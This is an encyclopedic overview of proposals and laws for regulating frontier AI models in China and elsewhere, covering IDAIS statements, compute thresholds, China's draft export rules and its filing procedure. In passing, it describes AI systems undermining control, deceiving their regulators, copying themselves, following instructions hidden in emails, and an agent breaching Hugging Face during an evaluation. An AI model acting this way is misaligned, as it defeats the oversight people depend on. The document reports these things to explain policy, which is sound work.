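# Domestic Regulation of Frontier AI Systems in Chinese and International Research

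## What domestic regulation of frontier AI means and who proposed it

Domestic regulation of frontier AI means the binding rules that a single state applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Most earlier proposals for AI law dealt with particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. From 2023, researchers in China, North America and Europe argued that states should regulate the models themselves, starting during training. Large language models could already write code and operate other software, and these researchers expected later models that might help someone build a biological weapon or that people could no longer control.

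### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest capability reached so far and could have dangerous capabilities. This combines two earlier definitions, one based on relative capability and the other on danger. The UK government's definition for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as reproduced by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks.

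Under a purely relative definition, a model is no longer regulated once competitors overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. If the definition depends only on danger, someone has to establish the danger before the rules apply. Anderljung and colleagues wrote "could" in their definition because they wanted duties to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their wording is too imprecise for a statute.

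Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOPs used in training measures how much computation went into a model. Some laws set a threshold for this total, above which duties apply.

A developer trains a model, and a provider offers the model, or a service built on it, to users. Large AI companies do both, while a start-up that runs its chatbot on another company's model is only a provider. A rule for providers alone does not cover a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff. Deployment means making a model available, whether through a chatbot, through a programming interface for other businesses, or by publishing the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and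 the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Treaties and company promises

Governments have also made agreements with one another about AI. The countries at the UK summit issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In July 2026, DW reported, representatives of 29 states, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Such texts are addressed to states, so developers have no duties under them until a state writes those duties into its own law.

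Company promises do apply to developers, but no authority enforces them. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found them very similar to the Seoul Commitments, which grew out of that year's AI summit in South Korea. In both, companies promise to look for severe threats by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A company that drops such a promise risks damage to its reputation but, in most cases, would not be fined.

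### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known Chinese-Western case for turning such promises into law comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which scientists draft and sign joint statements. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement. Besides Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the signatories from Chinese institutions were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

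The bilingual text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) sets out its domestic proposals in two short paragraphs.

The proposal begins with registration, which means telling an authority that a model exists, without needing permission. Registration would be mandatory for creating, selling or using any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Its purpose was to show governments emerging risks that they currently miss. It is the lightest duty in the text and applies most widely. Read literally, it would apply to a hobbyist who downloads a covered model and trains it a little further at home. A capability threshold is also awkward because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether its maker had to register it.

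Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models would have to submit to independent third-party audits of their information security and their models' safety. They would also give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their risk-management policies, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside evaluations and after deployment. The predictions are an unusual requirement, and a regulator could later compare them with what happened to learn how well the developer understands its own product.

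The signatories also wanted states to define red lines and immediately terminate any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. They left the red lines to be defined later and offered no method for terminating copies on other people's computers. The missing method is a serious gap because the registration clause is based on the assumption that such copies exist.

The last clause is the strongest, and its English and Chinese versions differ. In English, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross the red lines. In Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval (以获得监管机构的批准). The Chinese wording describes licensing, a rule that forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The English can be read the same way, and Russell read it that way in the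 press release, saying that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

On 10 and 11 March 2024 the group met in Beijing and supplied the missing limits. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
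- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently cause its designers or regulators to misjudge whether it could cross any of the other four lines.

A regulator could test some of these far more easily than others. A laboratory can give a model the opportunity to copy itself and see whether it does, but no experiment can determine what counts as an "undue" increase in power. If a system crosses the deception line, its test results on the other four are much less useful.

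The Beijing statement extended the domestic registration proposal to cover training runs as well as models, and allowed the threshold to be based on either computation or capability. Because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, a government could learn of a model before it exists. The signatories wanted registration to begin immediately and to let governments stop dangerous models from circulating, not just know about them. They put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that a country gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic regulations met common standards.

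The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the most regulatory detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) bases developers' duties on a model's capabilities. States would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing is enough below these thresholds, but above them a developer must submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. States should mandate regular testing and independent audits before deployment, and auditors should have enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. The Venice text is more tentative about permission than the Chinese version of 2023. Under it, states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment.

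The Venice meeting was also the first to discuss the period after release at any length. The signatories argued that testing before release is insufficient because advanced systems will interact with users and with each other in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, reports on the use of AI in critical systems, and run-time checks that safely shut a model down when it operates outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Each state would need an authority able to detect and respond to domestic incidents. The signatories also suggested that engineers might have a personal duty to the public, as doctors do.

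The two later meetings added more to the case for urgency than to the design of domestic rules. The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception. Its signatories said that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they again called for mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring before and after deployment. They also called for internationally verifiable red lines and research on systems that are safe by design.

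The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the central forecast that within a year, non-state actors with minimal technical capacity will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. In 2023 the first group had written of an existential risk "in the coming decades". The London signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to evaluate them.

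### Whom the signatories represent

None of these people signed on behalf of a government. Diplomats call such unofficial exchanges Track II talks, which sometimes help prepare official ones. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits a separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua with helping to prepare the US-Chinese government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

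Some IDAIS signatories have close ties to the people who write the rules or work for companies that must follow them. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. According to the organisers' own account, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement when the scientists presented it to them.

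Some evidence suggests that this kind of activity matters inside China. In a June study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In its account, those worries led to the association partly through the participation of prominent Chinese figures in international forums and joint statements.

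It is harder to tell how far China's leaders share the scientists' concerns. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", in the translation DW used. DigiChina's *Forum*, part of a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published an analysis of his World AI Conference speech. The analysis identified his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but found no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its designers intend) in the scientists' sense. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

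"Red lines" has more than one meaning in the Chinese debate, too. At the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, government advisers including Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of China's cabinet, called on the state to set red lines for AI. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that they were worried about jobs and data security. China's filing procedure for generative AI already resembles a licensing regime, as AI Safety in China noted in its review of 2024, but it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Chinese regulators thus hold something like the power of approval that the 2023 signatories asked for, but have used it mainly on other risks.

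### The argument for regulating the model itself

The IDAIS statements are short and mostly state conclusions, but two longer papers give the reasoning. Anderljung and colleagues published one of them in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley Park meeting. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and three companies that the proposed rules would bind: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim.

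They start from three problems. The first, the unexpected capabilities problem, is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computation, yet particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have appeared suddenly. (Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the paper acknowledges.) Capabilities also grow after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it cannot do alone.

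The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot fully control a model once people use it. Users get around safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads and follows. The harm often depends on context that the developer never sees, because the same text may serve a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The third is the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than could build it. Models spread through open release, imitation and theft. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights publicly in breach of the terms. Imitation is slower, and an openly released equivalent of DeepMind's protein-structure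 system AlphaFold 2 took about two years.

Together, the three problems are a reason not to rely only on sector-specific rules. Such rules work when the regulator can identify the users in advance, as with hospitals or power companies. But if a model may have capabilities its developer has missed, and anyone may obtain it, the dangerous user is probably outside every regulated sector. The state therefore has to act earlier, during development and at release, and keep monitoring afterwards.

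Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulating frontier AI. The first is a process for setting safety standards that involves experts, companies and civil society, since few standards for frontier models existed in 2023. The second is visibility for regulators through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance. The weakest option here is voluntary certification, which they consider insufficient. Stronger options are a supervisory authority that can fine companies or bar them from the market, and licensing.

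They are somewhat cautious about licensing. A licence to deploy a model would work roughly like the approval of a medicine. Licences to develop are rarer in other industries, but they see reasons for them, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first. They cite as precedents experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States even for testing, and the American programme that controls who may possess dangerous pathogens. They write that licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities and might have been excessive for the models of 2023. They also warn that rules could become fixed too early, burden safety research and give incumbent companies an advantage. That last risk deserves weight, given where several of them worked.

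The second paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), appeared in its final form in *Science* in May 2024. Four of its 25 authors held posts at Chinese universities: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Its distinctive proposal is that strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches a certain capability milestone and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can therefore support the same law.

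The programme also calls for registration of key information on frontier systems throughout their life cycle, incident reporting, and monitoring of supercomputer use. External auditors should have on-site access from the start of development, including to a model's internal workings. Developers would carry the burden of proof through safety cases and would be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should stay free of undue bureaucracy. Until the laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures they will take if a model shows a given dangerous capability.

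These proposals agree on a great deal, but they are not independent. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang helped write both the *Science* paper and the first IDAIS statement, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto contributed to both of those and to *Frontier AI Regulation*. No one had results from a working regulatory system of this kind, so the case for one rests on reasoning about the technology and on comparison with aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

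### What the proposals leave to each state

A legislature that accepted all of this would still have to write most of the statute, including whom it covers. The scientists call for thresholds without fixing a number, and they don't specify whether the duty falls on the developer, the provider or, as in the 2023 registration clause, everyone who uses a copy. They also haven't settled on what should happen before release. At different times, the same group has asked for notice to an authority, an independent audit and prior approval, which impose very different burdens.

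Rules that apply after release must specify which incidents a developer has to report, how quickly, and whether an old model must be assessed again if a new technique makes it more capable. The state also needs a rule for when to intervene. It can wait for proof that a system has crossed a red line, by which time the harm may have happened, or act on an early warning and sometimes stop a harmless product.

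Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a new agency or an existing one should make these decisions. They are firmer that the regulator needs its own experts, because a regulator without them depends on the companies it supervises for its knowledge and may end up serving those companies' interests.

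## Which models and developers the rules cover

Legislators have had to choose the threshold that the IDAIS scientists left open, and most have chosen an amount of training computation. Some laws and drafts add or substitute other measures: a model's size, its test results, its rank among competitors, its developer's revenue or spending, or its field of use. The thresholds differ enough that the same Chinese model can be above the European one and far below the Californian one.

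### Training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks the capabilities that would create such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

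The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than that amount. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the same threshold appeared in California's SB 53 and in an American export rule of January 2025, which the government rescinded that May. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act also use it. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry used 10^26 in a draft of its own, saying it had looked to international practice.

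Treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several and found thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that nobody has a reliable way to judge how dangerous a model is from the amount of computation used.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the best-known defence of using training computation to decide which models to regulate. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, computation is an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk, since more computation tends to make models more capable and more capable models can do more harm. Outsiders also have some chance of checking a developer's figure, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers.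 Among the alternatives, model architecture is difficult to quantify, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data.

How accurate the filter must be depends on what happens to the models it selects. If the developer only has to register, including a harmless model adds little burden. If the developer must wait for permission, a mistake could delay a useful product by months. A threshold that works for registration may therefore work poorly for licensing.

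Sara Hooker, whom Scholefield and colleagues also cite, objects to such thresholds because the link between computation and capability is only an observed regularity. It may not hold for the next model, and computation is an even less reliable guide to risk. This is a good objection to treating 10^26 FLOP as a measure of danger, but it has less force against using the figure to decide which models an authority should examine first, provided the authority can also examine others, as the Commission can.

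### A worked example

A common approximation for the computation used in training is C = 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments from which a language model learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

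Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula is the number of active parameters, those that process a given token, and not the total.

ChinaTalk lists a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B among the largest Chinese ones. By the naming convention of its developer, Alibaba, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. On the assumption that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the sum is:

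C = 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk also puts at roughly 2 × 10^25. Using all 2.4 trillion parameters in the formula would give about 5 × 10^26, which is about 25 times too high and would wrongly place the model above every threshold in force.

| Rule | Test | The example model |
|---|---|---|
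| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Above the line |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Below the line |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 FLOP | Below the line |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | More than $100 million in computing, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | Probably below the cost line |
| Announcement 48 (Chinese draft) | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Above the parameter line |

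The European result depends on the assumed amount of data, since the model would be below 10^25 FLOP with fewer than about 17.5 trillion tokens. The Californian result is much less sensitive to this assumption, because Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The entry for the AI Kill Switch Act is based on a rough calculation. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the training run takes about 14 million chip-hours and costs about $36 million. The cost would still be under $100 million if either assumption were too optimistic by a factor of two, but not if both were.

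### Efficiency gains and computation after training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. A dangerous capability found at first only in models above California's threshold would then be available in models well below it. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, to get much of the large model's ability at a small fraction of its training cost.

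Meanwhile, companies with growing budgets train more models above any fixed threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The state has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves if it wants to keep covering the same level of danger, but raise it if it wants to keep covering only the leading models. A legislature should decide whether "frontier" means the most advanced models or the dangerous ones before it lets anyone else set the threshold.

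Heim and Koessler would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months, which is faster than any parliament works. The EU act lets the Commission change the act's threshold through secondary legislation. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions once a year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Computation used after the initial training is a separate difficulty. Developers now use a great deal of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total, and the EU also uses a cumulative figure. But another company may do the extra training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more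 than a third of the original training computation. The hobbyist whom the first IDAIS statement would have required to register is far below that threshold.

No such addition captures the computation a model uses while answering. The same model can often solve harder problems when it has longer to work on them or when its user runs many copies at once. This computation happens after release, on hardware that may belong to the customer, and the amount varies by request. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include it. Including it would be hard because a developer can estimate training computation in advance but cannot know how much computation its customers will use on one difficult task two years later.

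### Parameters and rank in Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. It would require a licence to transfer the weights and other core technology of certain large models abroad. It would not govern which models a company may offer inside China, but it contains the clearest numerical thresholds for frontier models that any Chinese authority has proposed.

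A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability has reached a "global leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平), which an explanatory note defines as the global top ten.

By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 met the computation test. Four met the parameter test: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models that large, but all had ones near or above 1 trillion parameters.

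ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better proxy for the Chinese frontier than computation. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and a mixture-of-experts design gives them more capability for each operation than a conventional model would. A test based only on FLOP therefore understates how capable these models are, but a test based on total parameters overstates it. The example model has 25 times as many parameters as it uses on any token, but it isn't 25 times as capable as a conventional model with 95 billion parameters.

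Developers also choose the number of parameters themselves, and ChinaTalk expects that some might design models with just under 2 trillion to avoid the rule. For others, staying below that threshold would conflict with their plans. In September 2026 Alibaba announced that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Efficiency gains are a problem for a parameter threshold too, because a later model with fewer parameters can match an older, larger one. Further training can also improve a model without changing its parameter count.

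The ranking test avoids both difficulties because it applies to the finished model, including any work the developer did after initial training, and an efficient small model can qualify. But it is very broad. The note refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume (how often users send the model requests), safety performance, training efficiency and "others". Rankings often differ, so a developer may be in the top ten on one list and absent from another. A cheap and popular model of modest ability could qualify through call volume alone.

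The catalogue could even cover a model because that model is among the safest in the world. This would be perverse in a safety law, but it makes more sense in an export rule, since one purpose of the catalogue is to keep valuable technology, including methods for making models safe, in China.

Like any purely relative measure, a rule based on rank also stops covering a model once enough competitors overtake it. The commerce ministry accepts this for exports. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers in which a spokesperson said that the ministries would remove technologies from the export catalogue once they were no longer advanced. It would be a mistake to drop models this way under a rule about biological weapons or loss of control.

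Training data can also bring a model under the rules, but news reports and lawyers describe this ground differently. The Straits Times reported that the draft would restrict models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats training on important data as a separate ground, so a model can be covered because of its data even if it is small, or because of its size. ChinaTalk also treats the three tests for core technology as independent of the data. The lawyers' reading seems better because they work through the draft's individual entries and exceptions.

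One of those exceptions covers a model trained on important data if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the model meets several other conditions, including that it does not reproduce the data in its output. For core data, the most sensitive class, the draft would prohibit export altogether. All of these entries remained proposals in mid-November 2026, and only a temporary duty to register exports was in force.

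### Tested capability

A capability threshold is the most direct measure of whether a model is dangerous. It accounts for efficiency gains, because it covers any model that can help build a weapon, however little computation was used to train it. It also accounts for later training, if someone tests the model again.

Capability test results come late and depend on the tester. The campaign group PauseAI proposed to cover models whose capabilities developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the group admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce. Testing a trained model gives firmer evidence, but small changes in how a tester phrases the questions can alter its score considerably. A developer that wants to avoid being covered also has little reason to look for the phrasing that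 produces the best performance.

Announcement 48 contains a more specific capability test for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft's test covers how deeply an agent can carry out a task, how accurate it is, how often it succeeds and how well it can operate other systems. Calling a product an agent is not enough to restrict it. These properties relate more directly to concerns about autonomous systems than a parameter count does. But an agent's success rate depends on the tasks and tools used in the test, so without a standard set of tasks, two laboratories could honestly report very different figures for the same product.

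Computation and capability work better as successive criteria than as competing ones. An authority can use computation to identify early on which developers to ask for tests. It can then use the results to decide how strict the duties should be, much as the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice.

### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. If that developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. New York's amended act uses the same revenue threshold. This threshold spares universities and young companies, which have fewer staff to write reports.

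Revenue, however, is a poor indicator of danger, because a laboratory funded by investors can train a leading model before it sells anything. In California, such a company would still have the basic duties, but the heavier ones would not apply until its revenue reached the threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, ties its financial thresholds more closely to the system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. The bill was still in committee in late November.

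The earnings test, read literally, excludes a newly released system because it has no earlier sales. Regulators might treat a new model as a version of an old product, but developers would have a reason to argue that it is a separate one. A company that gives its weights away might never earn $500 million from the model, however many people run it. Under California's test, the same company could qualify through revenue from its other businesses.

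Unlike a FLOP threshold, the $100 million test also weakens as computing prices fall. At the chip speed and price assumed in the example above, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price of computing halves, the threshold rises to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without any vote in Congress. Efficiency gains would meanwhile reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, and the two trends together would leave increasingly capable systems uncovered. Legislators could index the amount to computing prices, but the test would then differ little from a FLOP threshold.

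### Companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed deciding which companies the law covers mainly by features of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties for its frontier AI work as a whole.

Much of their case is that technical measures of a model go out of date quickly, and that models that reason at length before answering have made training computation a less complete guide to capability. A company's total spending changes more slowly and includes the cost of experiments, reinforcement learning and running the models, which a limit on a single training run can leave out.

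Much of what a regulator would want to check also depends on the organisation. Whether thieves can copy a model's weights depends on the company's security, for example, and whether staff report a bad test result depends partly on how managers treat them. A developer can also cause harm with a model it never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agent came out of an internal evaluation with an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after the disclosure, covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that prompted it. Company-wide duties would cover internal work without anyone having to decide when a model counts as released.

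The approach works less well for developers that build capable models cheaply. If legislators set the spending threshold by the budgets of the largest American companies, the rules would miss a rival that gets similar results for much less money. This is a realistic possibility, since The Straits Times described Chinese start-ups in 2026 as closing the gap while charging lower prices. A company test also doesn't address someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. And spending alone cannot distinguish a developer of general-purpose models from a carmaker with a large budget for self-driving software, so the definition still needs some description of the technology.

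The disagreement is narrower in practice than the labels suggest, because who is covered and what duties they have are separate decisions. A law can identify a developer by one model above 10^26 FLOP and then require it to protect all its weights and its whistleblowers. SB 53 already does this in part. The stronger argument in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is about duties, namely that security and internal use need company-level rules. Spending is better as an additional test for coverage than as the only one, because if it were the only test, a low-spending developer could build a highly dangerous model and have no duties.

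### Classification by use in China

China's binding rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public and have no minimum size, which makes them far broader than the American laws. China Briefing (2026), a business advisory publication, reports that developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the cyberspace regulator by the end of 2025. By the estimates above, none of them would have been a frontier model in California. But a company that lets only its own staff use its model can be outside the Chinese rules, however capable the model is.

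TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, is developing a finer classification. In July 2026 it released a draft standard that sorts AI applications by the setting they are used in, their task, and their capability and autonomy. An assessor then weighs how likely and how severe each risk is, and gives the application one of five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". If more than one level applies, the strictest is used. According to China Briefing, the grading depends on this assessment, not on the amount of computation used in training. National standards of this type are usually voluntary, though regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding law.

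The advantage of grading AI by application is that it focuses regulation where people could get hurt. The same model may be harmless in a shopping assistant and dangerous in control of a power station, though its training compute is the same in both. More efficient training hardly affects the grade, because the grade depends on the application. A product that becomes more autonomous through later training can move up a level at its next assessment.

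Regulating AI by its use works only when someone declares that use. The operator of a product that helps doctors will tell an assessor what it does, but a criminal will not register an application for writing malicious code. Anderljung and colleagues raised the same objection to sector-specific rules. Announcement 48 includes uses of this kind in its export prohibitions, which cover AI-assisted cyberattacks and agents aimed at highly sensitive systems in defence, government or critical infrastructure. These prohibitions can stop a company from selling a tool designed for attack. A general model that happens to be good at attacking has no such declared purpose, so the ministry's tests of size, rank and capability would apply instead.

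Chinese legal scholars have tried to combine the two approaches. The government has published no draft of a comprehensive AI law, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes, but several academic groups have written their own. In March 2024, one group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, proposed a category of "critical AI" (关键人工智能) with stricter duties. It would include AI used in critical information infrastructure and AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity. It would also include foundation models above thresholds that regulators would set for computation, parameters or scale of use.

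The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences uses a list of activities, which the state would draw up and revise, instead of a general category. Both drafts leave the most difficult choice to an authority. The authority can quickly extend a list to cover a new danger, but until it publishes the list, a developer cannot tell whether its next model will be covered. Zhang's group at least names the quantities that would count, computation and parameters, so a developer could record them from the start of training, even before it knows the threshold.

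## Registration, filing and licensing before a model is offered to the public

A law may require the developers it covers to notify the regulator before releasing a model (registration) or to get the regulator's permission (licensing). China's filing procedure, or bei'an, is somewhere between the two. Formally, a provider submits documents for the record, but in practice it waits for the regulator to accept them.

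| Duty | What the state learns | What it can refuse | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who made the model, and the facts on a set form | An incomplete form | Staff time |
| Filing in China | The provider's own safety tests, and how the service answers | On paper, an incomplete file; in practice, a launch | Tests, documents and a wait of months |
| Licensing | Whatever it needs to reach a decision | Release, and in some proposals training | The wait, the conditions and the risk of refusal |

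An authority that can refuse a model must judge the evidence, which requires experts and a standard, whereas a registrar only has to check that a form is complete.

### The Chinese filing procedure

The duty to file comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Chinese regulators had earlier used this phrase for forums, group chats and livestreams, where people can spread opinions or organise. In practice it also covers ordinary public chatbots.

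Algorithm filing is older than the rules on generative AI. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, it began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it expanded to "deep synthesis" (generated text, voices and images), where both the companies that supply the technology and those that run the service must file. The filing procedure for generative AI services is separate and more demanding, and the cyberspace regulator based it on Article 17.

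A provider that offers its own model to the public needs a national filing. If its product only calls a model that someone else has already filed, it completes a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260 (2024) published to support the Interim Measures, allows a provider to build on another company's foundation model only if that model has been filed.

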